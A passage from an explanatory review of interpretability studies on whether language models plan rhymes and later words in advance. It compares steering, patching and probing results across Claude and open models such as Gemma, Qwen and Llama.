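The suppression tests are better evidence about Haiku's normal behaviour, because they act on features that Haiku had activated on its own. But the researchers usually suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which both removes the feature and pushes the model away from "rabbit". A model might avoid the word under that push even if it had not been relying on the feature. Setting the feature to zero, as Hanna and Ameisen did with "accountant", would better test whether Haiku needs it.

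The effect of injecting a feature also depends on how strongly it is injected, and Jacopin notes that the paper gives no numerical strength for the poetry interventions. In another of the paper's case studies, which turned antonyms into synonyms, the output changed only once the injected features reached about four times their natural activity. If "green" needed a similar strength, the experiment shows the effect of an unusually strong signal at the line break, and a signal of ordinary strength might have less effect. Jacopin also points out that both Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic has checked the experiment from start to finish.

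The position test alone can't show that Haiku normally chooses the word at the line break, because that may only be where an intervention has the most influence. But even without an intervention, the "rabbit" features were active at the line break and nowhere else. The injection, the suppression and the graph have different weaknesses, but all three suggest that Haiku chooses the word at the line break.

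The evidence for planning in the carrot couplet is strong and meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The "rabbit" features at the line break cause the last word and help produce the "like" that leads up to it. The evidence that other couplets work this way is much weaker, since only the injection test used a random sample.

Lindsey and colleagues also argue that Haiku considers several alternatives rather than only predicting its own future output, because the features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together. Both features could be active because both words rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppress one feature, the other can take its place, but this doesn't show that Haiku compared the two words.

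### Later results on newer Claude models

Anthropic has since published at least two more tests of planned rhymes, using newer models and different methods. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the same carrot couplet in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from that description, rewarding the pair for accurate reconstruction.

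The description of Opus's state at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and also mentioned "habit". This is weak evidence by itself, because the describing model began as a copy of Opus and could have guessed "rabbit" from other information in the state, such as the carrot. The researchers also warn that the descriptions contain invented details.

They therefore used the description to change the poem. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then reconstructed a hidden state from each version. With R for the reconstructing model, the steering vector is

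Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They added a scaled version of Δ to Opus's hidden state only at the line break. When the scale was large enough, Opus stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", about equally often. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

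The researchers also replaced the whole state at the line break with the one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude 3.5 Haiku when done at the layer where the 2025 study had located the plan. A second method that doesn't depend on the transcoder therefore supports the original finding, although the same company carried out both studies.

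The result for Opus is harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that its plan may matter most at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that their reconstruction is too inaccurate. Opus may also have been partly recalling a known couplet. Without steering, it wrote exactly the same second line as Haiku, a line that had been public since March 2025. If Opus was recalling it, the couplet is a poor test of how the model composes a new one.

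The other study avoids this problem by using a different couplet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the method finds a direction in the hidden state that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. The researchers averaged each direction over a thousand texts.

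The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and Sonnet went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight." The researchers then swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light". Sonnet now wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light". Unlike "green" in the Haiku experiment, "light" keeps the rhyme, so the new line is closer to what the model might have written on its own.

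This is a neat example of a planned word affecting an earlier one, but it is a single couplet. The researchers also made the exchange at every token position, so the result can't show where Sonnet keeps the plan. The "light" direction was present where Sonnet chose "morning", and "morning light" is a common phrase, so a simple association between the two words might explain the change. Making the exchange only at the line break would test whether Sonnet, like Haiku, carries the rhyme forward from there.

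## Do open models write a line toward its rhyme?

In 2026 two groups looked for similar planning in open models and reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues described implicit planning as "a universal mechanism", while Hanna and Ameisen concluded that "even large models seldom plan far ahead".

Both groups found that changing a model's state at the end of the first line can change the rhyme at the end of the second. This alone is weak evidence of planning, because a model that chooses its last word only when it gets there would still use the end of the first line to find the rhyme. The groups disagree about backward planning, or whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it.

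### Steering from one rhyme to another

Maar and colleagues chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as "-ight" and "-air", which they call rhyme families. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each family, then used 85 to compute steering vectors and 20 to test them. They tested the same 23 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models as in their article experiments. These include each size with and without instruction tuning, except Qwen3 32B, which has only an instruction-tuned open version.

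They steered with a scaled difference between average hidden states, as in the earlier example of "sick" and "pain". With h̄ for the average over a family's training lines, the vector from family A to family B is

s(A→B) = 1.5 · (h̄_B − h̄_A)

A multiplier of 1 moves the state by the difference between the two averages, but slightly larger multipliers worked more consistently. For each model and each of 20 pairs of families, the researchers kept the layer and position where steering worked best. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers.

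One test line was "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Gemma2 9B normally continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered toward the rhyme "-ain", it tended to end the second line with "sun and rain", which fits a house better than "every trick".

For every test line, each model wrote 50 versions of the second line. When steered toward a new rhyme family, most models rhymed with it about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without steering. The steered rate was substantially lower than the unsteered rate only for Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B without instruction tuning, which were also the weakest at rhyming without steering.

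Most of the rhyming words are single tokens, and the results hardly changed when the researchers used only first lines that end in such a word. This suggests that steering doesn't just swap one token for another, as it might if all the words in a rhyme family ended in the same token.

The vectors control the rhyme sound much better than the exact word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two of the strongest models between "night" and "light" after a first line ending in "tight". This changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word, like "rabbit" in Haiku, may develop only in larger models.

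### Completing the line without its rhyme

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues remove the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second. They give the model only what remains, such as "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that it is part of a poem. If the model often adds "trick" or another "-ick" word, the line's wording alone makes the rhyme likely. They call this regeneration and score a model by how often the new word belongs to the intended rhyme family.

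They estimated the chance level from how often the regenerated words belonged to one of the other rhyme families. Every model scored above it. The regenerated words fell in the new family after steered lines about as often as they fell in the line's own family after ordinary lines, so steering had changed the earlier words to suit the new rhyme.

The researchers also measured where in the line steering takes effect. They ran ordinary couplets through a model with and without steering and compared its predictions at each token of the second line. If p is the ordinary distribution over next tokens and q the steered one, their difference is

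D(p, q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero if the distributions are identical. The researchers counted the tokens where it exceeded 1, and also those where the model's top prediction changed. In one couplet, steering Gemma3 27B from "-ee" to "-ight" changed its top prediction after the line's first word, "Now", from "it" to "all". Steering can therefore affect a line almost from the start, but "Now all" doesn't obviously make an "-ight" rhyme easier than "Now it" does.

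Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on these measures. Maar and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction tuning may strengthen planning, but there are other possible explanations. The regeneration score includes lines that never rhymed, which puts models that rhyme poorly at a disadvantage. Each model also completes its own lines, so a larger model may score higher because it guesses missing words better, and an instruction-tuned model because it varies its wording less.

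A more serious problem, which the chance level doesn't correct for, is that rhyme and subject are related. A first line that ends in "night" or "bright" is probably about darkness or light. The second line tends to stay on that subject, so its missing word may well be "light" even if the model did nothing to prepare for the rhyme.

### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

Maar and colleagues also studied how information about the rhyme reaches the middle of the second line in the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and can each draw on different positions. Two heads, in layers 30 and 31, were especially important. They attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they noticeably affect the next word only at certain points, usually late in the line. The feed-forward networks in layers 30 to 39 then turn the output of these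 heads into predictions of particular words.

To measure how much the two heads contribute, the researchers ran the model without steering but gave these heads the outputs they have under steering. They then compared the model's raw scores for two tokens, the one that begins the steered ending and the one that begins the ordinary ending. With d for the first score minus the second, the share of the steering effect that the two heads recover is

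(d_heads − d_ordinary) / (d_steered − d_ordinary)

For the brick house, steering raised d from −2.6 to 5.48. Changing only the two heads raised it to 4.61, recovering 89 percent of that increase. Over four couplets, the share recovered ranged from 59 to 93 percent. In one couplet, the heads recovered 66 percent, but d was still −1.07, so the model would have kept its original ending.

The researchers looked at places where steering had a large effect, and four couplets are too few to show how often the heads matter. But the result offers a plausible explanation of how the rhyme can influence words before the last one.

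### How Qwen-3 finds its rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then had smaller Qwen-3 models complete the couplets, choosing the most probable token at each step. They checked the rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, or 80 percent if matching vowels counted, as in "craze" and "page". After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit." The smallest model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing," which doesn't rhyme.

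For up to 100 successful couplets per model, they drew feature circuits of the kind they had used for "accountant", starting from the rhyming word and working back. One of the couplets was:

"Fury burns where calm once stayed,
Hope flickers where the shadows laid"

The 14-billion-parameter model shows little sign of a plan when it begins the second line. About halfway through, features that usually appear a few words before the end of a line of verse become active. They cause the model to attend to the end of the first line, which other features mark. The model then uses attention to copy features for the sound "-ayed" into the second line. The "-ayed" features stay active until the model writes "laid", and then end-of-line features lead it to stop.

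Hanna and Ameisen tested these steps by changing the features. Near the start of the second line, they multiplied by five the features for an approaching line ending, and all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words early. Sometimes the models rhymed several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". On couplets where the models had always rhymed, multiplying the same features by minus five reduced rhyming to below 20 percent in all but the smallest model. Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line had a similar effect, though the lines still read fluently.

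This is good evidence for the circuit, but the circuit doesn't require much planning. The model can write half a line without taking the rhyme into account, then look up the sound it needs. The sound features at the end of the first line also describe "stayed", a word already in the text, so they could represent that word rather than one to come.

### Do steered lines suit the new rhyme?

To change the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the sound features at the end of the first line by minus three and added the features for a different rhyme there at seven times their original strength. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, or about 60 percent if a matching vowel counted as success. They describe the 40 percent as moderate, given that the model normally rhymes only 60 percent of the time. But they steered only couplets that the model had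 rhymed, which should have made the task easier. On the other hand, their automatic search missed many sound features, which may have made steering less effective.

They then tested whether the model had prepared for the new rhyme. Suppose they steer it from "-ayed" to "-ight", and it writes a new second line. They remove the last word from both the new line and the original, which leaves "Hope flickers where the shadows" for the original. The model then completes both, with the first line and the steering still in place. If it had written the new line to end in "-ight", it should complete that line with an "-ight" word more often than it does the original. The model found the new rhyme about equally often for both.

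The reverse comparison looks more favourable to planning, but it is poor evidence that the models built the original lines around their rhymes. With steering off, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 100 percent of the time after the original lines, but only about 60 percent after the steered ones. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the first figure is inflated. The test included only couplets that had rhymed, and the models always took the most probable token, so after an original line a model simply repeated its earlier choice.

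Steering changed the words before the rhyme. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the steered lines departed from the originals sooner than randomly sampled lines did. But these changes didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so different wording under steering isn't enough to establish backward planning.

### Preparing a phrase such as "in the night"

In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model showed something closer to a plan. Its circuit contained a feature for a particular word, such as "night", that was active before the model was due to write that word. The "night" feature seemed to promote the whole phrase "in the night".

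Hanna and Ameisen tested such features outside poetry by amplifying them while models continued fragments of children's stories. The model normally continued one fragment with "She saw a cat and started to follow it", but with the "night" feature amplified, it wrote "She saw a cat in the night". Amplifying a "dream" feature produced phrases such as "recurring dream" and "American dream".

The researchers counted a full success only if the output contained the word, made sense, and had changed before the word to accommodate it. Claude first checked whether the text made sense, and the researchers then examined a sample by hand. The share of full successes rose with model size but reached only about 10 percent at 14 billion parameters. Strong steering often made a model put the word where it didn't belong or write nothing but the word.

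The experiment therefore shows that these features can set up a short phrase, but not that they usually do. "In the night" is also common enough that the model may treat it almost as a unit. Hanna and Ameisen found such features in only a small minority of couplets and say their uncertainty about them is rather high.

### Why the two studies disagree

The models are part of the reason. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma3 1B rhymed slightly better than the much larger Qwen3 8B, both instruction-tuned. In both families, *Where's the Plan?* replaced the state at the last word of the first line with one from a line that called for a different rhyme. The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared.

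| Model size | Gemma-3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 78% | 42% |
| 12 or 14 billion | 90% | 63% |
| 27 or 32 billion | 85% | 76% |

These figures come from only five pairs of first lines, and they concern the rhyme rather than the words leading up to it. Still, they suggest that Hanna and Ameisen studied a model family in which such effects are relatively weak. This can't be the whole explanation, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models and found that these models' lines led to the intended rhyme more often than chance.

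The tests also gave the models different information. In the regeneration test, the model has only the unfinished second line, so even a slight lean toward one rhyme can affect the score. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model still had access to the new rhyme sound. A model that rhymes well could then finish many lines that had not been written for that sound, such as by ending "Hope flickers where the shadows" with "fight". But the success rate was only 40 percent, so lines better prepared for the new sound could have done much better.

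The two groups' steering vectors also contained different information, which is another likely cause. Hanna and Ameisen selected features that respond to word fragments that share a sound. Maar and colleagues used an average difference, which includes anything that tends to distinguish lines ending in, say, "night" from lines ending in "rain". It may therefore have given the models a subject as well as a rhyme, and a line about moonlight will lead to "light" more easily than a line about something else. This could explain why only Maar and colleagues' steered lines suited the new rhyme, but neither group tested it.

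The groups also require different amounts of preparation as evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues count any score above chance as evidence of backward planning. A model could score above chance by writing most of the line without using the rhyme, then using "-ight" to choose the ending "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen would call that local planning, which they distinguish from planning a whole line. Maar and colleagues still regard the two sets of findings as consistent, since both show weaker planning in smaller models.

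The circuits in Gemma2 9B and Qwen-3 also look fairly similar. In both, information from the end of the first line has most of its effect late in the second. This suggests that open models bring in the rhyme toward the end of a line and sometimes choose the last few words to suit it. There is much weaker evidence that they compose a whole line around its last word, as Haiku seems to have done with "rabbit".

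### What would a shared test look like?

A better test would separate rhyme from subject. *Where's the Plan?* already includes suitable pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". The two lines mean almost the same thing but rhyme with different words.

Each model could write many second lines for both versions. Researchers would then remove the first line and the last word, as in the regeneration test, and have one separate model complete all the lines. Using the same model throughout would prevent better guessers from scoring higher on their own lines. If r(B | A) is the share of lines written for rhyme A that the separate model completes with rhyme B, the amount of preparation for B is

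r(B | B) − r(B | A)

If 30 percent of the lines written after "fright" lead to an "-ight" word, but only 10 percent of those written after "fear" do, the difference is 20 percentage points. Removing the last two, three or four words instead of one would show how early the preparation starts. Researchers could then repeat the test while patching or steering the state at the end of the first line to find out whether that state causes the preparation.

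Steering strength also needs to be compared more carefully between models. Jacopin reran the method of Maar and colleagues on three models and found that the steering vector, which is the difference between the averages, had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The same multiplier therefore produces a much smaller absolute change in Llama. The comparison may still be fair, because hidden states can also differ in size between models. Reporting the vector's length relative to a typical hidden state would help readers judge this.

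In the same rerun, steering cut the rate of rhyming from 60 to 30 percent in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. However, Jacopin steered at a layer about 80 percent of the way through each model, whereas Maar and colleagues chose the best layer each time and had the most success with the last word when steering in earlier layers. Testing a range of layers and steering strengths would show whether the models really respond differently.

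The scoring must also exclude successes that the intervention produces by itself. When Jacopin injected "around" at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, the number of lines ending in "around" or a rhyme for it rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But this count includes lines in which "around" had already appeared before the end. With those lines excluded, the injection lowered the count from 20 to 4.

Finally, the test would need enough couplets to detect a modest effect. Hanna and Ameisen steered at most 100 per model, and a success rate of 40 percent on 100 couplets has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so their steered lines could have suited the new rhyme slightly better without the test detecting it. Reliably distinguishing 40 percent from 45 percent would take about 1,500 lines of each kind, preferably from many different first lines.

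## Where is the coming rhyme stored, and does the model use it there?

Most of the experiments on open models changed a hidden state at the end of the first line, which could mean either the last word or the line break after it. An effect at the line break is much better evidence that the model prepared its rhyme in advance than an effect at the last word.

### What an effect at each position can show

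Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", and researchers replace the hidden state at that word with the state from a line ending in "fear". Even a model that doesn't plan ahead would then change its rhyme, because it uses the state at this position when it generates the rhyming word.

A line break has no sound, so any information about the rhyme in its hidden state must have come from earlier positions through attention. If researchers change only this state and the rhyme changes, the model must have stored something there and used it later.

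But the model might have stored only the sound "-ight", copied from "fright", and still have to find a word with that sound when it gets to the end of the line. To check, researchers could take two first lines that lead to different words with the same rhyme, such as "night" and "light", and swap the states at their line breaks. The table shows what should happen in three kinds of model.

| | New rhyme patched in at the last word, in an early layer | New rhyme patched in at the line break | "Light" patched in for "night" at the line break |
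|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the rhyme when it needs it | Rhyme changes | No change | No change |
| Copies the sound to the line break | Rhyme changes | Rhyme changes | No change |
| Chooses a word at the line break | Rhyme changes | Rhyme changes | Word changes |

Researchers have also intervened at the last token before the rhyming word, where an effect is hardly evidence of planning. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, gave Gemma 2 2B a four-line poem that stopped just before its final word and injected a feature for "around" into one token at a time. This raised the probability of "around" from about one in 20 million to 46 percent at the last token and had no effect at any other token.

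This result differs from that of the position experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the effective position was the line break, several words before the rhyme. The first version of Jacopin's paper presented the result as a replication. In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin withdrew the claim to have found the same site and reported that the line break was "causally inert" in these models.

A later control experiment by Jacopin shows that the position of such a peak reveals little. Ten randomly chosen features, injected into the same model, also had their effect at the last token, where each raised the probability of the word it promotes most strongly. The effects were tiny, with no word's probability rising above 0.0004 percent. So the size of the effect depends on the feature, but an injection works best at the last token whatever word it promotes.

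### Probes at the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui compare the last word and the line break in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They used Claude to write 1,200 couplets, then cut off the second lines and had each model complete the couplets. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer and position to predict the rhyming word, using 1,000 of the completed couplets for training and the other 200 for testing.

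The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. At that distance, probes on ordinary text had done no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, probes at the first line's last word and at the line break did far better than that in the largest model of each family. They also clearly beat probes at tokens inside the second line, which are closer to the rhyme. If the models were only accumulating information as the second line went on, the rhyme should have become easier to predict, so the information seems to be concentrated at the end of the first line.

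To see how this depends on model size, Ma and Rui subtracted the accuracy at the first token of the second line from the accuracy at the line break. In Gemma3, the difference grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

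A successful probe at the line break does not rule out improvisation. Ma and Rui point out that the line break may attend strongly to the last word before it and pick up that word's sound without any later position using that information.

### Only one of the models uses it there

They therefore took five pairs of nearly identical lines, such as one ending in "doom" and one ending in "dread", and patched hidden states between the two lines of each pair, one position and layer at a time. They sampled 20 completions per pair.

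In Gemma3 27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word in the early layers changed the rhyme, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Over the same layers, the effect of patching the line break rose, peaking at layer 33, where 63 percent of the completions took the new rhyme. These results fit what Ma and Rui call a handoff, in which the model copies the rhyme information from the last word to the line break around layer 30, and later tokens get it from the line break. Patching the last word after that would be too late to change the rhyme.

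They found the handoff only in Gemma3 27B. When they replaced the line break's state at all layers at once, 67 percent of that model's completions took the new rhyme. In the other 13 models, the rhyme depended on the last word, and at most 7 percent of each model's completions took the new rhyme. The figure was 1 percent for Qwen3 32B and 2 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, even though probes could predict the rhyme from the line break in both.

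The way each family splits text into tokens does not seem to explain this. Gemma3 has separate tokens for the comma and the line break, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine them into one. But the smaller Gemma3 models split the text the same way as the largest, and patching their line breaks had almost no effect either.

For Qwen-3, the result fits the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen found, in which the model attends back to the end of the first line once it is well into the second. A model that looks up the rhyme this late does not need to store it at the line break. To test the circuit, Hanna and Ameisen found the five attention heads in each model whose attention to the end of the first line depended most on the features for an approaching line ending, and made them attend to the first token of the text instead. On couplets that the models had always rhymed, the rhyming rate fell far below 100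 percent.

### How solid is the 63 percent?

The figure comes from 100 completions but only five pairs of lines, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent. Ma and Rui resampled the five pairs to get a 95 percent interval of 48 to 78 percent. Resampling so few pairs usually understates the uncertainty, so the true rate for couplets in general could well lie outside that interval.

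The evidence that Gemma3 27B differs from the other models is much stronger. Even its least responsive pair gave 40 percent, whereas the intervals for all the other models end at 21 percent or lower. A separate check with steering vectors, based on 100 first lines for each of ten rhymes, found the same difference. Steering at the line break in Gemma3 27B produced the new rhyme 85 to 95 percent of the time between layers 30 and 40. It had no detectable effect at the line break in Qwen3 32B or the largest Llama.

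The prompts also included the first few words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they". Because these words were fixed, the experiment shows where the model gets its rhyme but not whether the rhyme influences how the line begins.

Steering at the line break works in at least one open model besides Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues found that it also works well in Gemma2 9B, which was not among the 14 models. Since it works in a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters but not in a Llama model with 70 billion, size alone can't explain the difference, and nobody has yet identified what does.

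### Five attention heads carry the rhyme

To find out how the rhyme gets to the line break in Gemma3 27B, Ma and Rui ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. The top three gave that word at least 95 percent of their attention. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. When they replaced the top five, 46 percent of completions used the new rhyme.

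A stricter test isolates the route through these heads. Take the lines ending in "fright" and "fear":

1. Run the model on the "fright" line, but with the state at the last word taken from the "fear" line. Record what the five heads output at the line break.
2. Run the model on the unaltered "fright" line and insert only those recorded outputs.

Although every other part of the model still received "fright" in the second run, 57 percent of completions across the five pairs used the new rhyme. That is 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole state at layer 33, but this estimate is rough because its interval extends past 100 percent. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did heads chosen for attending to the comma.

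The five heads are all in layers 28 and 30, just before the layers where the line break becomes effective. When Ma and Rui instead replaced the outputs of feed-forward networks at the line break, none of the completions took the new rhyme. So attention seems to bring the information to the line break in a form the model can already use.

### Can Gemma rhyme without the line break?

Patching shows that the line break can override the last word when the two conflict, but not that the model needs the line break. Maar and colleagues tested this need by blocking attention to one or both positions in Gemma3 27B. The model mostly failed to rhyme when both were blocked. When only one was blocked, it still rhymed well and its second lines still led up to their rhymes, though they did so most reliably when neither was blocked.

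Gemma3 27B usually follows the line break when both positions are available, but it can fall back on looking up the last word, as an improvising model would. Blocking the line break causes a small loss, which suggests that the model uses the line break in normal operation, and not only when researchers have inserted something there.

### Models with fewer than 3 billion parameters

Jacopin looked for a similar mechanism in four small open models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen3 models. In the test most like the one on Haiku, Jacopin gave a model three lines of a poem, injected the feature for a chosen word at the line break after the third line, and had the model write the whole fourth line.

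The injection had a strong effect, but only on the next word. In Gemma 2 2B, with one of the transcoders, "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and it never did without the injection. One typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the injected word but keeps the poem's original rhyme with "about". In Llama 3.2 1B, the injected word came first in 470 of 540 samples.

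Here the line break was also the last token before the model began to write, so this is the same effect as in the poem that stopped just before its final word. Steering the model toward a word changes whatever it writes next. In Haiku, by contrast, an injected word usually appeared only at the end of the line.

The two studies found their features in different ways, which could account for some of this contrast. Anthropic's researchers started from the output "rabbit" and traced back to the features that had helped produce it. The software for this tracing was not available for Jacopin's transcoders on a consumer graphics card, so Jacopin instead searched for features whose output vectors point toward particular words. Such features tend to make a model write the word immediately, so the search might miss features that represent a word for later use.

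To reduce this risk, Jacopin also examined every feature active at the line breaks and counted those that promote the coming rhyme. They were no more common there than in the middle of a line. In Gemma 2 2B, none of the features active at line breaks promoted the rhyme, compared with 0.28 percent of those active at the mid-line comparison tokens. But this check used only one prompt for each combination of model, transcoder and rhyme, and it would also miss a plan that doesn't directly promote rhyming words.

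Patching the whole state avoids the problem because it doesn't require finding any features. Jacopin used pairs of poems that were identical until the last word of the third line, and replaced the line break's state at every layer with the other poem's. Gemma 2 2B switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

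Without patching, the model produced the right rhyme in only 357 of 1,260 lines, or 28 percent. If the line break had fully controlled the rhyme, patching should have produced the new rhyme in roughly that share of lines. It did so in less than 1 percent. The states at the two line breaks differed, so they contained some information about the last word, but changing this information had almost no effect on the rhyme. The experiment covers only one model, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8 percent of lines on this kind of poem.

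Jacopin thinks the results limit where the Haiku finding applies rather than refute it. Haiku is probably far larger than these models, and storing a rhyme at the line break may require more capacity than they have. The simplest explanation is that the small models improvise, but Jacopin doesn't conclude this from a failure to find a plan. Size alone doesn't explain the results for larger models, though, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama and Gemma2 9B differ in whether the Haiku finding holds.

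### A chosen word or a copied sound?

The patching experiments show that Gemma3 27B does not rely only on looking up the rhyme when it needs it, which rules out the first row of the table. They do not show whether the model copies a sound to the line break or chooses a word there. In all five pairs, the two first lines required different rhymes, so both mechanisms would produce the same result.

The five heads take their information from the last word, and the feed-forward networks at the line break appear to add nothing essential, which suggests that the heads simply copy the information to the line break. Haiku does more than copy at the line break, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". However, the last word's state at layer 28 may contain more than a sound. That position has access to the whole first line, so the model could already have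 narrowed down the possible rhymes there before the five heads passed them on.

In the smaller Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that represents the "-ight" sound. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a first line ending in such a word, but not on the line break after the second line, which completes the couplet. They combined this feature with a similar one for "-eep" to steer the model at the line break after a first line ending in "weep". In 832 of 1,000 samples, the second line ended with an "-ight" word. A matching feature in Llama 3.1 8B responded to "-ight" words but not specifically to the line breaks after them, which fits the failure of line-break steering in that model.

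The successful probes can't tell a word from a sound, either. The probability of the exact word splits into two factors:

P(word | state) = P(sound | state) × P(word | sound, state)

Suppose a state encodes only that the rhyme will be "-ight", and that the model ends 40 percent of such couplets with "night". A probe that always guesses "night" for this sound will be right 40 percent of the time, even if the model has not yet chosen a word. Success is easier if the probe gets five guesses, as in one of Ma and Rui's two measures. Evidence of a chosen word would require the state to predict which "-ight" word the model will use more accurately than is possible from the sound and the subject of the first line.

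Maar and colleagues came closest to the test in the table's last column when they tried to steer between "night" and "light" at the line break. Both words rhyme with the first line, so a copied sound could not favour one over the other. The shift of up to 50 percentage points in Gemma3 27B therefore suggests that the state at the line break can influence more than the sound.

But the extra influence may have come from the subject of the first lines. The researchers computed the steering vectors from a handful of first lines that each led to one of the two words at least 80 percent of the time. A line that strongly suggests "night" is probably about darkness or sleep. Adding that subject at the line break would make "night" more likely even if the model only chose the word when it reached the end of the next line.

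A more informative test would use first lines that share both their last word and their subject but usually lead the model to different rhyming words. If swapping the model's states at the line breaks swapped the words that end the second lines, neither a copied sound nor a change of subject could easily explain the result.

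## Do models plan whole answers and long passages?

Planning a rhyme or a noun involves a single word and the nearby words that depend on it. A plan for a whole answer would involve broader properties, such as its subject, length or conclusion. These are often easier to predict than a single distant word, but a prediction can succeed without a plan if the prompt makes a certain kind of answer likely.

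### Predicting a response from its prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the hidden state at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything. If H(x) is the state for the prompt x, and g(y) is some property of the response y, the probe learns the mapping

H(x) → g(y)

They chose six properties that the first token of the response doesn't give away:

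- the number of tokens in the response
- the number of steps in the solution to a mathematics problem
- which of four animals the model introduces into a story
- which of five options it picks after explaining its choice
- whether its answer to a difficult question is correct
- whether it takes the factually correct side on a disputed statement

The probes were small neural networks, and the main experiments used four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning. In the tuned models, the predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the actual ones. The probes also predicted the other four properties clearly better than chance. They still worked, though less well, when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Within each model family, the probes did better on larger models. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part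 of their response as soon as they have read the prompt.

A probe can easily beat chance on properties like these, because the prompt itself gives information about them. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem calls for a longer answer than a question about the capital of France, and a hard mathematics problem takes more steps than an easy one. Suppose half the prompts lead to answers of about 200 tokens and half to answers of about 600, with a standard deviation of 100 within each half. A probe that could only tell the two kinds of prompt apart would make predictions that correlate at 0.89 with the actual lengths, without any information about how the model would answer a particular question.

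As with single later tokens, the probes would have to outperform a good predictor that sees only the text of the prompt before they counted as evidence of planning. Comparing the probes with chance can't show that they do.

### Which animal enters the story?

Hanna and Ameisen object that studies of this kind look for a goal inside the model but not for reasoning about how to reach it. They tested this objection on the animal task. As described earlier, replacing the state at the end of the prompt seldom produced the other prompt's animal. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30 percent of cases. The effect was larger in Llama-3 8B, the only model that both groups tested, than in the Qwen-3 models.

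The stories also show little sign of preparation. One continuation reads "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". A cat or a squirrel would fit the same words, so even if the model had chosen the fox in advance, it did nothing to lead up to it.

Dong and colleagues found that their probes predicted the animal well at the start of the continuation, less well in the middle and better again just before the animal appeared. They suggest that the model begins with an outline, then concentrates on local wording. But they trained these probes on states at the end of the prompt, so the dip may only mean that later states represent the animal differently. Both studies also fit a simpler explanation, in which the story's first sentence makes some animals more likely, the probe detects this, and the model picks the animal only when it reaches that word.

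The patching experiment covered only animals. A state at the end of the prompt might still control the length of a response or the number of steps in a solution, and Dong and colleagues say that testing this is a main challenge for later work.

### Decoding the next paragraph

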